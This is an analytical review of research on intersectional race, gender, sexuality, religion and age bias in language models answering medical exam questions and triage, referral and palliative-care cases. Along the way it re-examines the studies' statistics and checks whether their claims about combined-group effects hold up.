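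The researchers took 2,364 MedQA questions about adults, leaving out any that mentioned sexual orientation, religion or psychiatry. Just before the final question in each, they inserted one sentence describing the patient as heterosexual or homosexual, as Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or as a combination such as homosexual and Catholic. Nine models answered, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.1.

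Stating that the patient was homosexual lowered accuracy in all nine models, by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the loss was significant in seven. Stating that the patient was heterosexual lowered it by 1.2 points on average, so nearly half of the loss may come from adding any irrelevant sentence about sexual orientation. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, had by far the largest loss, at 7.2 points for homosexual patients and 2.7 for heterosexual ones.

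Testoni and Calixto also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A hospital might send a case to a doctor whenever the model is unsure, which works only if the model is unsure about the right cases. They asked each question ten times and calculated confidence from how widely the answers spread over the four options:

> confidence = 1 − (entropy of the ten answers ÷ log 4)

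A model that gives the same answer ten times has a confidence of 1, and one that answers A seven times and B three times has a confidence of 0.56. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.56, the squared difference is 0.19 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. When the patient was described as homosexual, the Brier score rose by 32% for OpenBioLLM-70B and by 6% for GPT-5.1.

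The researchers then removed the answer options and had three models answer the questions in free text. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points for homosexual patients and by 0.6 for heterosexual ones. In one case, a man's liver failure had caused kidney damage. GPT-5.1 identified this cause when the text called him heterosexual. When the text called him homosexual, the model attributed the damage to HIV, which nothing in the vignette supported, and remained highly confident.

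### Whether the two losses add up

Testoni and Calixto write that combining the two attributes "often induces harms that exceed the additive effects of each cue alone". Their own accuracy table allows a check. The additive prediction for a homosexual Catholic patient is the change for "homosexual" plus the change for "Catholic", each measured from the original question. Four of the nine models show how much the results vary:

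| Model | Homosexual alone | Catholic alone | Additive prediction | Actual change together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.33 | +1.15 | +0.82 | −3.46 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | −2.37 | −1.10 | −3.47 | −5.58 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | −7.21 | −1.86 | −9.07 | −5.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.35 | −0.84 | −2.19 | −0.59 |

Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, the example that Testoni and Calixto highlight, lost 2.1 points more than predicted. OpenBioLLM-70B lost 4.0 points less than predicted, and less than it lost for "homosexual" alone. The combination hardly changed GPT-5.1's score.

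Nine models and three religions make 27 such comparisons. The combined loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses in 8 of them, once by only 0.05 points, and is smaller in the other 19. On average, the separate losses add up to 3.6 points, while the combined loss is 2.8. Measured by Brier score, the combined harm exceeds the sum in 9 of 27 cases, with one tie. The results are "non-additive", as the abstract says, but mostly because the combined loss is smaller than the sum, not larger as the term suggests.

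Other parts of their account are better supported. In 15 of the 27 cases, the combination lowered accuracy more than either attribute alone, though this is a weaker claim than saying it lowered accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate effects. In seven of the nine models, a combined profile had the lowest accuracy of all the versions in the main experiment. So there is fairly good evidence that combined profiles often get the worst result, but poor evidence that the effect is more than additive. The paper's conclusion also extends the finding about combinations to free-text answers, but the free-text experiment tested only sexual orientation.

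The additive prediction used here is arguably too pessimistic. Any added sentence may distract a model, and summing two separate losses counts that distraction twice, while the combined version adds only one sentence. For five models, Testoni and Calixto also paired "heterosexual" with each religion. This allows a fairer test of whether changing "heterosexual" to "homosexual" lowers performance more when the vignette also states a religion. It did in 9 of 15 cases, all from the three smaller models, compared with 5 of 15 for the same five models under the first method. The six exceptions came from the two 70B models, and the average interaction was close to zero.

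That split between models could be partly due to chance, because the three cases for each model share the same "homosexual" and "heterosexual" scores. If OpenBioLLM-70B did unusually badly on the "homosexual" version by chance, all three of its combinations would seem milder than predicted. The accuracy figures also use one randomly chosen answer per question, from a model whose output is partly random. If a fifth of the questions changed between right and wrong from one version to another, the 95% margin of error on each interaction would be about 2.5 points, which is larger than the 2.1-point excess for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B.

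How the identity is inserted also affects the results. Testoni and Calixto repeated part of the experiment with the identity in the opening line, as in "a 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual". OpenBioLLM-70B's loss for "homosexual" halved to 3.5 points, and for two of its three combinations, the combined loss was now slightly larger than the sum of the separate losses. Across the three models they tested fully in this way, this happened in 4 of 9 cases, compared with none of 9 when the identity was in a separate sentence. Because the interaction can change direction when the same words move to another part of the vignette, it is probably not a stable property of the model.

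### Hidden combined errors

The result for Llama-3.2-3B is the closest in this experiment to a failure that single-attribute checks miss. Adding "homosexual" or "Catholic" alone did no noticeable harm, but adding both lowered the score by 3.5 points. Averages mask a failure only when another group does unusually well, whereas a tester who inserts one attribute at a time would miss this one regardless, because they never test the combined profile. The drop is too large to dismiss easily as chance, although it is the most striking of 27 cases.

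An average can't show which questions caused the fall. A hidden combined error is a question that the model gets wrong when a tester changes two attributes together, but not when the tester changes either one alone. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches general text for similar errors. The program replaces words for race, gender or body type with alternatives drawn from social media posts, first one at a time and then in pairs. It discards rewrites whose grammatical structure no longer matches the original, then compares the model's output on the original with its output on each remaining rewrite. The grammar check removed 97.6% of the rewrites.

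In one film review, the program changed "British" moviegoers to "Pakistani" ones and "people" to "trans women". GPT-3.5 rated the review negative after either change alone and positive after both.

Souani and colleagues ran the program on 18 models, using four collections of legal texts and one of film reviews. The combined changes altered the output in 14.6% of tests. Of those alterations, 16.6% (about 2.4% of all combined tests) were hidden, meaning that neither single change had altered the output. The hidden share ranged from 7% for models based on RoBERTa to 38% for those based on Legal-BERT. About 17% of the single changes that altered an output had no counterpart among the combined changes that did, so testing only combined changes would have missed them.

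These figures can't be used as medical error rates because the program counts changed answers rather than wrong ones, and the tasks differ greatly. In one task, the model labels European laws from a list of 100 topics, and GPT-3.5's output changed in 91% of combined tests. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the only chatbot models in the study, are also several generations old.

Randomness is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to repeat the test on medical questions. Suppose a model ignores identity completely but changes 10% of its answers at random. Then 81% of the changes in the combined version would look hidden, because neither single version happened to change (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). Souani and colleagues reduced this risk by turning off random sampling. A medical version would need several things:

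- exam questions with a trustworthy answer key, checked by doctors for each attribute and for the combination;
- four versions of every question, for a White man, a Black man, a White woman and a Black woman, with nothing else changed;
- repeated runs of each version, to measure how often answers change without any change of profile;
- a count of the questions that the model gets wrong for only one of the four profiles.

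The last item provides a built-in control. If identity had no effect, the number of questions the model gets wrong for one profile alone should be about the same for all four profiles. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the model got 24 wrong for the Black woman alone and 12 wrong for each of the other three profiles alone. If chance distributed these 60 errors, each profile would have about 15, and the probability of the Black woman having at least 24 would be below 1%. All four counts are needed because her 24 hidden errors would mean little if the White man had 24 too.

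Testoni and Calixto's experiment includes ten answers to each of four versions of a question: the original, two with a single change and one with both changes. Their answers to individual questions would therefore be enough to count hidden combined errors for sexual orientation and religion.

### Race and gender in general question answering

The largest recent test of race and gender together comes from outside medicine. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (April 2026) tested six models on 5,232 questions from a public benchmark of social stereotypes. Each question describes two people. In one question, a Black man and then a White woman walk up to the narrator, and the model must say who was trying to buy drugs. The text reveals the answer in half of the questions, and in the other half it doesn't, so the correct choice is "unknown".

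When the text left the answer open, five of the models correctly chose "unknown" at least 99% of the time, but Llama-3 did so only 24% of the time. When the text gave the answer, accuracy ranged from 74% for Llama-3 to 93% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Boufaied and colleagues also report that five of the six models were more accurate when the right answer went against a stereotype. That finding needs checking because, for race and gender, their table gives each model the same figure for accuracy on these questions as for its bias score, a separate measure. GPT-4o, for example, has 0.98 for both, which would mean that nearly all of its definite answers matched the stereotype and that it nearly always rejected the stereotype when the text contradicted it. Both can be true only if the test contained very few such questions, and a copying error seems at least as likely.

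The group measures are inconclusive. The benchmark's fifteen labels for race and ethnicity and two genders make up to 30 combined groups, so an average group has about 3% of the questions, and its subgroup fairness score could not exceed about 0.03 however badly the model treated it. The reported scores of 0.02 or lower are therefore weak evidence of fairness. When the text gave the answer, differential fairness was infinite for five of the six models, because at least one group received no favourable answers.

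The study also can't show whether the effects of race and gender add together. Boufaied and colleagues started with 15,960 questions and kept only those in which the two people differ in both race and gender. They removed the questions in which the people differ in race alone or gender alone, which would have shown the separate effects.

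## Triage decisions and free-text answers

Unlike exam questions, most medical decisions have no answer key. In an emergency department, staff decide how urgently each patient needs a doctor, and two experienced nurses may reasonably choose neighbouring urgency levels. If a model's rating changes with the patient's gender, that shows unequal treatment but not which rating was wrong. Free-text advice has the same problem, because two different replies can both be acceptable.

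### Twelve profiles for each emergency patient

Many American hospitals sort emergency patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (not urgent). In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to assign these levels. They took 205 patients from the Boston hospital database that Young and Matthews used for EQUITRIAGE and dropped those with mostly missing data. They gave each remaining patient twelve profiles, one for every combination of six racial groups and two sexes, and kept the complaint and vital signs the same. This made 2,280 scenarios, which implies that 190 patients remained.

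The largest gap came from GPT-4o-mini, which rated Native Hawaiian women as more urgent than White men, with averages of 2.38 and 3.05 respectively. Lee and colleagues call this nearly a full triage level, though it is closer to two-thirds of one. Their figures show White men as the least prioritised group in only three of the seven models, although they write that this was true of every model. In one of the three, Claude 3 Sonnet, White men tied with Asian men. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku gave their least urgent ratings to American Indian patients.

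These preferences go against the usual pattern in human care. Young and Matthews cite a matched-case study in which African American patients got less urgent ratings than White patients and waited longer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, five of the seven models rated Black women as more urgent than White men. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but did not test this. A more urgent rating can also move a patient ahead of someone who is sicker.

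The averages for four of the models seem to cover far fewer than 190 patients. GPT-4o-mini's average for White men is 3.046, but each rating is a whole number, so the closest possible averages over 190 patients are 3.042 and 3.047. All twelve of that model's averages fit a sample of 65 patients. Claude 3 Haiku's averages fit 60 patients, GPT-4o's fit 44 and Claude 3 Sonnet's fit 42. The other three models' averages fit the full 190 to within rounding. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the missing patients were the ones whose rating stayed the same under every profile, GPT-4o-mini's largest gap would be 0.23 levels across all 190 patients instead of 0.66.

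### A combined test that does not measure interaction

Lee and colleagues report three significance tests for each model, for sex, for race and for "Sex × Race". That last label usually means a test of interaction. Here it refers to a Friedman test, which ranks the twelve ratings each patient received and checks whether some profiles tend to rank higher than others. A strong effect of race would make this test significant even if gender had no effect at all. After correction for multiple comparisons, the results were:

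| Model | Sex | Race | All twelve profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Not significant | Significant | Significant |
| GPT-4o | Not significant | Significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
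| o3-mini | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

No model has the pattern "not significant, not significant, significant", which would indicate a failure in a combined group that the single-attribute tests missed. With GPT-4o, the race test found a difference that the twelve-profile test missed, so testing combined groups is not always more sensitive. The last two rows contradict Lee and colleagues' statement that every model showed at least one significant bias.

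The published averages do allow a rough calculation of the interaction. The table takes White men as the baseline and covers the three models with significant results on all three tests. A positive interaction means that the model rated the group as less urgent than race and gender added together predict:

| Model | Combined group | Additive prediction | Actual rating | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
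| GPT-4o-mini | Black women | 2.29 | 2.58 | +0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Native Hawaiian women | 2.26 | 2.38 | +0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Black women | 2.52 | 2.33 | −0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Native Hawaiian women | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black women | 2.62 | 2.52 | −0.10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Native Hawaiian women | 2.76 | 2.60 | −0.17 |

Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku rated Native Hawaiian women the most urgent of all twelve profiles. With Haiku, the gap between their average rating and that of White men equals the separate effects of race and gender added together. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap is smaller than that sum. GPT-4o-mini also rated White women 0.29 levels more urgent than White men, but gave Black women and Black men the same average. The direction of the interaction for Black women depends on the model. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages,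 so some of the interactions may be due to chance.

Anyone with the individual ratings could test this properly. For each patient, they would subtract the woman's rating from the man's within each racial group, then check whether the six differences vary by race more than expected by chance.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) tested for an interaction between race and gender in 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays by models including GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. The effect of race did not differ significantly between male and female patients for any model or outcome. The result closest to significance was for GPT-5.4's stated confidence (p = 0.053 before correction). The researchers conclude that race affected the answers similarly for men and women. This is slightly too strong, because a test can miss a small interaction, but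 the study provides better evidence than a twelve-profile test can.

### Step-by-step prompting

Lee and colleagues also asked four of the models to reason step by step before giving a rating. The gap between the profiles rated most and least urgent narrowed in all four, from 0.66 to 0.22 levels for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.63 to 0.23 for Claude 3 Haiku and from 0.57 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but only from 0.30 to 0.21 for GPT-4o. Sonnet no longer showed a significant difference on any test. Race still affected the ratings from both GPT models, and sex still affected those from Haiku.

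The p-value for GPT-4o's twelve-profile test moved in the opposite direction, from 0.52 to 0.01, although its gap was narrower. This is probably because the sample was larger and could therefore detect a smaller difference. GPT-4o's averages under step-by-step prompting are consistent with 118 patients instead of 44. If the patients left out each time were those whose rating never changed, its largest gap across all 190 patients would have grown from 0.07 to 0.13 levels.

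Young and Matthews got much worse results from the same technique, step-by-step prompting. In EQUITRIAGE, it made four of five models change their ratings more often when the patient's gender and name changed. The share of ratings that DeepSeek-V3.1 changed rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Its ratings also became more unequal on average. The share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating exceeded the share in which the man did by 4.4 percentage points without step-by-step prompting and by 8.6 points with it.

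The fifth model, Gemini-3-Flash, changed its ratings about as often as before, but it now put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Ratings that are nearly all the same can't differ much between groups, and they are useless for triage. Agreement with the hospital's nurses fell for all five models. Step-by-step prompting may help some models, but a hospital would have to test its own model before relying on it.

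### A gender gap that disappears with age

The clearest interaction in these experiments is between gender and age. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, wrote one description of a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Wong changed only the patient's age and gender and asked three models whether the patient should go to the emergency room, see a doctor by appointment or manage at home. Each model answered 30 times for each profile. The percentages sent to the emergency room were:

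| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

With 65-year-old men as the baseline, the additive prediction is that Claude would send 97% of 25-year-old women to the emergency room, but it sent only 7%. This 90-point interaction is far beyond chance. Averaged over the three ages, Claude sent 99% of men and 69% of women. A single-attribute check comparing men with women would therefore have easily revealed a problem, but not that it affected only the youngest women.

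Wong attributes the result to the models settling on a different diagnosis for young women, idiopathic intracranial hypertension. This is raised pressure inside the skull without a tumour or other known cause, and it mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors often manage it through outpatient clinics, whereas a possible brain tumour is a reason to go to the emergency room. Claude diagnosed the condition in all 30 replies about the 25-year-old woman. It also mentioned the condition in every reply about the 25-year-old man, but 29 of those replies also listed a tumour or similar growth.

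The other results fit this explanation less well. Gemini mentioned a growth in 87% of its replies about the 25-year-old woman but never sent her to the emergency room. Claude gave 87% of the 38-year-old women the supposedly less urgent diagnosis but still sent all of them to the emergency room. The diagnosis probably matters, but age seems to affect urgency in other ways too. Wong could separate these effects by telling the models the diagnosis and asking only about urgency.

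Wong argues that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause, because raised pressure can permanently damage sight. On that view, recommending appointments for young women was an error. But Wong did not ask doctors to judge the replies, and many of the appointment recommendations included phrases such as "urgent evaluation". Wong also tested only one case, so the results are weak evidence about triage for chest pain or a broken wrist.

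EQUITRIAGE covers thousands of cases, and there the gender gap often grew with age. Young and Matthews counted the pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating and divided by the number in which the man did. A ratio above 1 means that the changes went against women more often:

| Model | All ages | 18 to 44 | 45 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 | 0.91 | 1.66 | 2.13 |
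| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.11 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.68 |

GPT-4.1-Nano comes close to real masking. Its overall ratio is 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.27, so a comparison by gender alone finds no clear bias. But among patients aged 65 and over, the changes went against women far more often than against men, while among younger adults they went slightly against men. If a third of the 9,346 pairs fell in each age band, the older group would have about 184 changes against women and 109 against men, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. The difference among younger adults is less certain.

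Young and Matthews changed the patients' gender but not their age, so the older patients had different illnesses from the younger ones. In both Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, the bias against women was strongest for chest pain, with ratios of 4.8 and 9.1. A model that underrates chest pain in women would therefore look more biased in whichever age group had more chest pain cases. This could also explain part of the disagreement with Wong, whose single case involved a disease of young women.

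The same data show little interaction between race and gender for Black women. With DeepSeek-V3.1, changes against women exceeded changes against men by 4.2% of pairs among White patients, 3.8% among Black patients and 6.9% among Hispanic patients. If about 8% of the sample was Hispanic, as at the hospital, the margin of error on the 2.7-point difference between Hispanic and White patients would be about 3 points.

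### Triage with agreed answers

Researchers can tell an unequal rating from a wrong one if doctors first agree on how urgent each case is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's consumer health service in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, and used clinical guidelines to assign every one an urgency level, from staying at home to going straight to the emergency department. They varied race, sex and other details within each scenario.

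Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that race and gender had no significant effect, but that the service rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of respiratory failure. This under-triage is a much larger problem, and comparing profiles would not have revealed it. The Epocrates summary gives results for race and gender separately but not for combined groups, and a test with 30 scenarios could detect only fairly large differences between combined groups.

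### Black transgender and Black homeless patients

Mahmud Omar, who led the review of 24 bias studies described in the opening section, was also first author of another experiment on emergency decisions, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. Some also recommended mental health assessments because of a patient's background, without a medical reason.

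Several of the backgrounds combined two attributes. According to the summary in *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025), the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, hospital admission and mental health assessment for patients described as Black and homeless, as Black transgender women or as Black transgender men. These differences don't show that the combination itself mattered, because a model that reacted only to the word "homeless" would produce the same result for Black homeless patients. Calculating the interaction would also require results for patients described only as Black and for patients described only as homeless.

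Two later studies that share authors with this one give some of those comparisons. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, ran 100 stomach and bowel cases through ten models. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for patients whose background was not stated, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.44 times as high for Black transgender men. The odds also rose for homeless patients of every other race, and were 1.49 times as high for patients described only as low-income, so poverty seems to explain much of the result for Black homeless patients. Levartovsky and colleagues acknowledge that crossing all the attributes might reveal patterns their design missed.

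In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, by contrast, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that twelve models answering questions about 100 dizzy patients recommended mental health referrals less often for the same groups. Compared with patients with no stated background, the recommendation rate was 12.2 percentage points lower for Black transgender women, 9.1 points lower for Black homeless patients and 7.7 points lower for homeless patients whose race was not stated.

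Adding "Black" to "homeless" lowered the rate by another 1.4 points, and the two intervals overlap. If calling a housed patient Black also lowers the rate by 1.4 points, the interaction is zero. The differences were smaller when the case contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that the models relied on identity partly to fill in missing medical information.

The studies used different illnesses and different sets of models, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Together they are good evidence that these labels affect mental health referrals, but poor evidence for any general rule about whether referrals rise or fall. For example, a claim that models send Black transgender women to psychiatrists too readily would be wrong for the dizziness cases.

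### Bias in answers about palliative care

Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, compared questions about one identity attribute with questions about several. Their collection, PCAD, covers ethnicity, age and diagnosis, but not gender. It contains 100 provocative questions built on a prejudice, such as whether Black patients need fewer opioids because they tolerate more pain, and 84 pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's identity. GPT-4o answered all the questions in July 2024, and three palliative care doctors independently judged each answer or pair.

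| Type of question | One attribute | Several attributes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative questions | 29% biased | 38% biased | 0.18 |
| Paired questions | 27% biased | 24% biased | 0.70 |

Neither difference is significant, and the two go in opposite directions. Adding a third attribute also made little difference. For provocative questions, the rate was 38% with two attributes and 39% with three.

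The significance test was probably too weak to detect a difference. The published test statistics are so small that they fit a comparison of only six numbers, one rate per grader for each type of question, and such a test can hardly reach significance however large the difference. The confidence intervals are more useful and imply that the nine-point difference for provocative questions has a margin of error of about 14 points, so several attributes could make the answers somewhat less biased or much more biased.

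Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the provocative questions about several attributes differ from the single-attribute questions in more than the added attribute. A question that contains two prejudices has more to correct, so GPT-4o might have missed one of them without treating the combined group worse than the separate groups.

The doctors also disagreed about what counts as bias. In the paired questions, at least one doctor found bias in 57% of the pairs, but a majority did so in only 15%. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, described as White in one version and Hispanic in the other. GPT-4o said yes both times, which would count as correct under an answer key, but for the Hispanic patient it added advice about cultural factors and possible fears of addiction. All three doctors called this stereotyping, and two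 also thought it might lead someone to withhold the drug.

### Readability in "Dr. Bias"

In *Dr. Bias*, Kondrup and Imouza measured how a model's medical advice was written, not whether it was correct. They combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups into 84 profiles. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrote 500 medical questions for each profile without being told who the patient was. It then answered each question with a short patient description added, producing 42,000 replies.

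Their main measures were the length of the reply and two standard readability scores. Both scores are calculated from the number of words per sentence and syllables per word:

| Patient's sex | Reading ease (higher is easier) | School grade needed |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 5.9 | 22.5 |
| Female | 4.8 | 22.7 |
| Intersex | −3.5 | 24.6 |

Advice for men and women was almost equally hard to read, while advice for intersex patients was harder. By ethnicity, American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the hardest text in all five medical areas, followed by Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. White and Asian patients got the easiest.

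A reading level of 22 years of schooling seems implausibly high for patient advice, and the scores may be partly an artefact. Together, they imply sentences of about 40 words. Chatbots often reply in bulleted lists, and a readability program may count a whole list as one sentence if the items have no full stops. The labels could also matter, because repeating "American Indian or Alaska Native" makes a reply's sentences longer and its score worse without making the advice harder to follow. Kondrup and Imouza did not check whether the medical content was correct, but they plan to do so in later work.

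They write that the differences were "greatly amplified" for combined groups. On several measures, the three largest differences were about twice as large when they divided patients by both sex and ethnicity as when they used ethnicity alone. Black and Indigenous intersex patients got the most complex advice.

If the effects of sex and ethnicity add, the largest gap between combined groups equals the sum of the largest gaps by sex and by ethnicity. When those two gaps are similar in size, the combined gap is about twice either one, so this doubling is not evidence of an interaction. Kondrup and Imouza's single-attribute comparisons had already found intersex patients and Indigenous patients at a disadvantage, although they say that looking at sex or ethnicity alone would obscure these inequities. The combined analysis adds that people in both groups got the hardest text. This supports only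 the claim about the worst result, not either of the stronger claims.

### Disease stereotypes as a possible cause

Wong's results suggest that identity could affect an answer when the model links a disease to a kind of patient and gives that link too much weight. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such links in patients invented by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before they answer. The models wrote 36,000 American cases of 18 medical conditions, and the researchers compared the invented patients with real statistics.

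For the typical condition, Black patients' share of the invented cases was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini, 31 points with DeepSeek-R1, and 15 points in an earlier test of GPT-4. The models also exaggerated real gender differences, so a disease that is somewhat more common in women nearly always affected women in the invented cases. A sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning justified these choices by describing a disease as "more prevalent in" some group, but never used actual figures.

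Docking and colleagues report race and gender separately, so the results for combined groups are unknown. If 70% of a model's invented patients were Black and 30% were women, Black women could make up between 0% and 30% of the patients.

One earlier figure does cover a combined group. Lee and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 wrote cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. It made the patient Black in 97% of the cases and a Black woman in 81%. At most 3% of the patients were women of other races, so women made up 81% to 84% of the total. If GPT-4 had chosen race and gender independently, 79% to 81% of the patients would have been Black women. Separate links with Black patients and with women are therefore enough to explain the 81% figure.

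Separate associations with race and gender can still produce an interaction on the additive scale. Suppose that, among patients with joint pain, a model suggests lupus, which is more common in women and in Black people, for 1% of White men, 4% of White women and 3% of Black men. If the model multiplies the two associations, it will suggest lupus for 12% of Black women, twice the additive prediction of 6%, even without a stereotype specific to Black women. Some of that excess may be medically appropriate because actual disease rates also differ, so a researcher would have to compare the model's figures with those rates before calling the excess a bias.

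Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, tested a task closer to diagnosis than inventing a patient with a given disease. They described two ten-year-olds who were alike except for one attribute and asked seven current models which child was more likely to become obese. The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most models usually chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White one. Models can therefore apply a link between a group and a disease to an individual patient. But each pair differed in only one attribute, so the study can't show what happens when two such links apply to the same child.

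A model's strong stereotype also does not always affect its decisions. The cases o3-mini wrote for Docking and colleagues had the largest excess of Black patients, but its triage ratings in Lee and colleagues' experiment did not differ significantly by race, by sex or across the twelve profiles.

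## Patient records and clinical prediction models

Most of the studies in this section test clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of an event such as a stroke. One examines doctors' notes and another examines computer-written X-ray reports. None tests question answering, but they are relevant to it because their groups differ in size, as they do in any hospital, which makes it easier for averages to hide failures in a combined group.

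Language models also learn from patient records and read them when helping doctors. Andrews and colleagues cite an experiment in which models could tell a patient's race from notes even after researchers had removed mentions of race, although people could not. A disparity in the notes could therefore affect a model's answer even when the question doesn't mention race.

### Words that discredit a patient

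Andrews and colleagues searched the notes of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital for four kinds of words that can cast doubt on a patient. Evidential words such as "complains" report a statement without endorsing it, and judgmental words such as "claims" suggest disbelief. The other two kinds were negative words such as "combative" and stigmatizing words such as "faking". For each kind, the researchers counted a patient as unjustly described if the words appeared in their records, on average, more than a tenth as often as in the records of the patient with the highest average. They call this cut-off arbitrary. The word search also doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same word, such as "user" in "drug user" and "wheelchair user".

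Andrews and colleagues found no violations of differential fairness, which limits the ratio between any two groups' rates, when they compared patients by race alone or by gender alone. They then compared eight groups that combined race and gender, which make 28 pairs, on all four kinds of words. Of these 112 comparisons, 110 violated differential fairness. They concluded that the differences in treatment "can only be revealed in intersectional views".

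But the two tests had very different thresholds. The single-attribute test let one group's rate fall to 80% of another's (an ε of about 0.22), while the combined test used the limit of about 1% described earlier (an ε of 0.01). Two groups with rates of 10% and 9% would pass the first test and fail the second, whether they were women and men or Black women and White men.

The researchers also published the totals behind their comparisons, which make it possible to apply both limits to both kinds of group. The table uses the average number of words per record, not the share of patients above the cut-off, and assumes that the published group sizes are the right ones to divide by:

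| Comparisons | Outside the 80% limit | Outside the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| By race or by gender (28) | 9 (32%) | 27 (96%) |
| Between combined groups (112) | 41 (37%) | 107 (96%) |

Most of the contrast disappears when the same threshold is used on both sides. The original result is probably due more to the stricter threshold than to the combined groups.

Differences between groups would also exceed a 1% limit most of the time by chance alone. Suppose doctors described exactly 10% of every group unjustly in the long run. With 512 Asian women and 662 Latina women, the measured rates would differ by more than 1% of their value in about 95% of such datasets. Even for White men and White women, the two largest groups, they would do so in about three-quarters. Andrews and colleagues left significance tests to future work.

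Another result suggests that group size affected the calculation, although a rate shouldn't change systematically because a group has more members. In the full data, White patients had the worst results whenever fairness was violated, but when the researchers drew 500 records from each group, Black women had the worst results.

The researchers also applied subgroup fairness, which weights each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's size, and found 69 violations in 112 comparisons. They set the tolerance at 95% of the largest score for each kind of word, so only scores within 5% of the largest should fail, which makes it hard to explain why more than half of the comparisons did.

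None of this shows that the doctors treated everyone alike. The published totals imply about 65 evidential words per 1,000 records for White men, 73 for White women, 77 for Black men and 88 for Black women. Adding the separate race and gender differences to the rate for White men predicts 85 for Black women, so the differences are roughly additive. For Latina women, the rate is 105 against a prediction of 89, a larger excess that would be worth testing properly.

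Later work has treated the 2023 finding as settled. In *See Me, Believe Me*, Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva (2024) cite it as evidence that some injustice is visible only when attributes are combined, then use an algorithm to draw a causal diagram from the same hospital's notes. The diagram has arrows from both race and age to judgmental words, and they interpret these arrows as an intersectional effect. However, the arrows show only that both attributes matter, and they would look the same if the effects of race and age were additive.

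### A glaucoma model that missed White men most often

Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, present a free toolkit that compares a model's errors by race, by gender and by both together. Their example predicts which patients will need glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis. It uses records from All of Us, an American research programme that recruits heavily from groups that medical research has neglected. They report the true positive rate, which is the share of patients who had surgery whom the model correctly flagged:

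| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| White | 78% | 45% | 61% |
| All | 72% | 56% | |

The gap is 8 points by race, 17 by gender and 33 between the best and worst groups when race and gender are combined. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 10 points would pass the model on race but not on gender, so checking each attribute separately would still reveal a problem. But averages can mislead, since the model missed more than half of the surgeries among White men even though White patients overall were only slightly behind.

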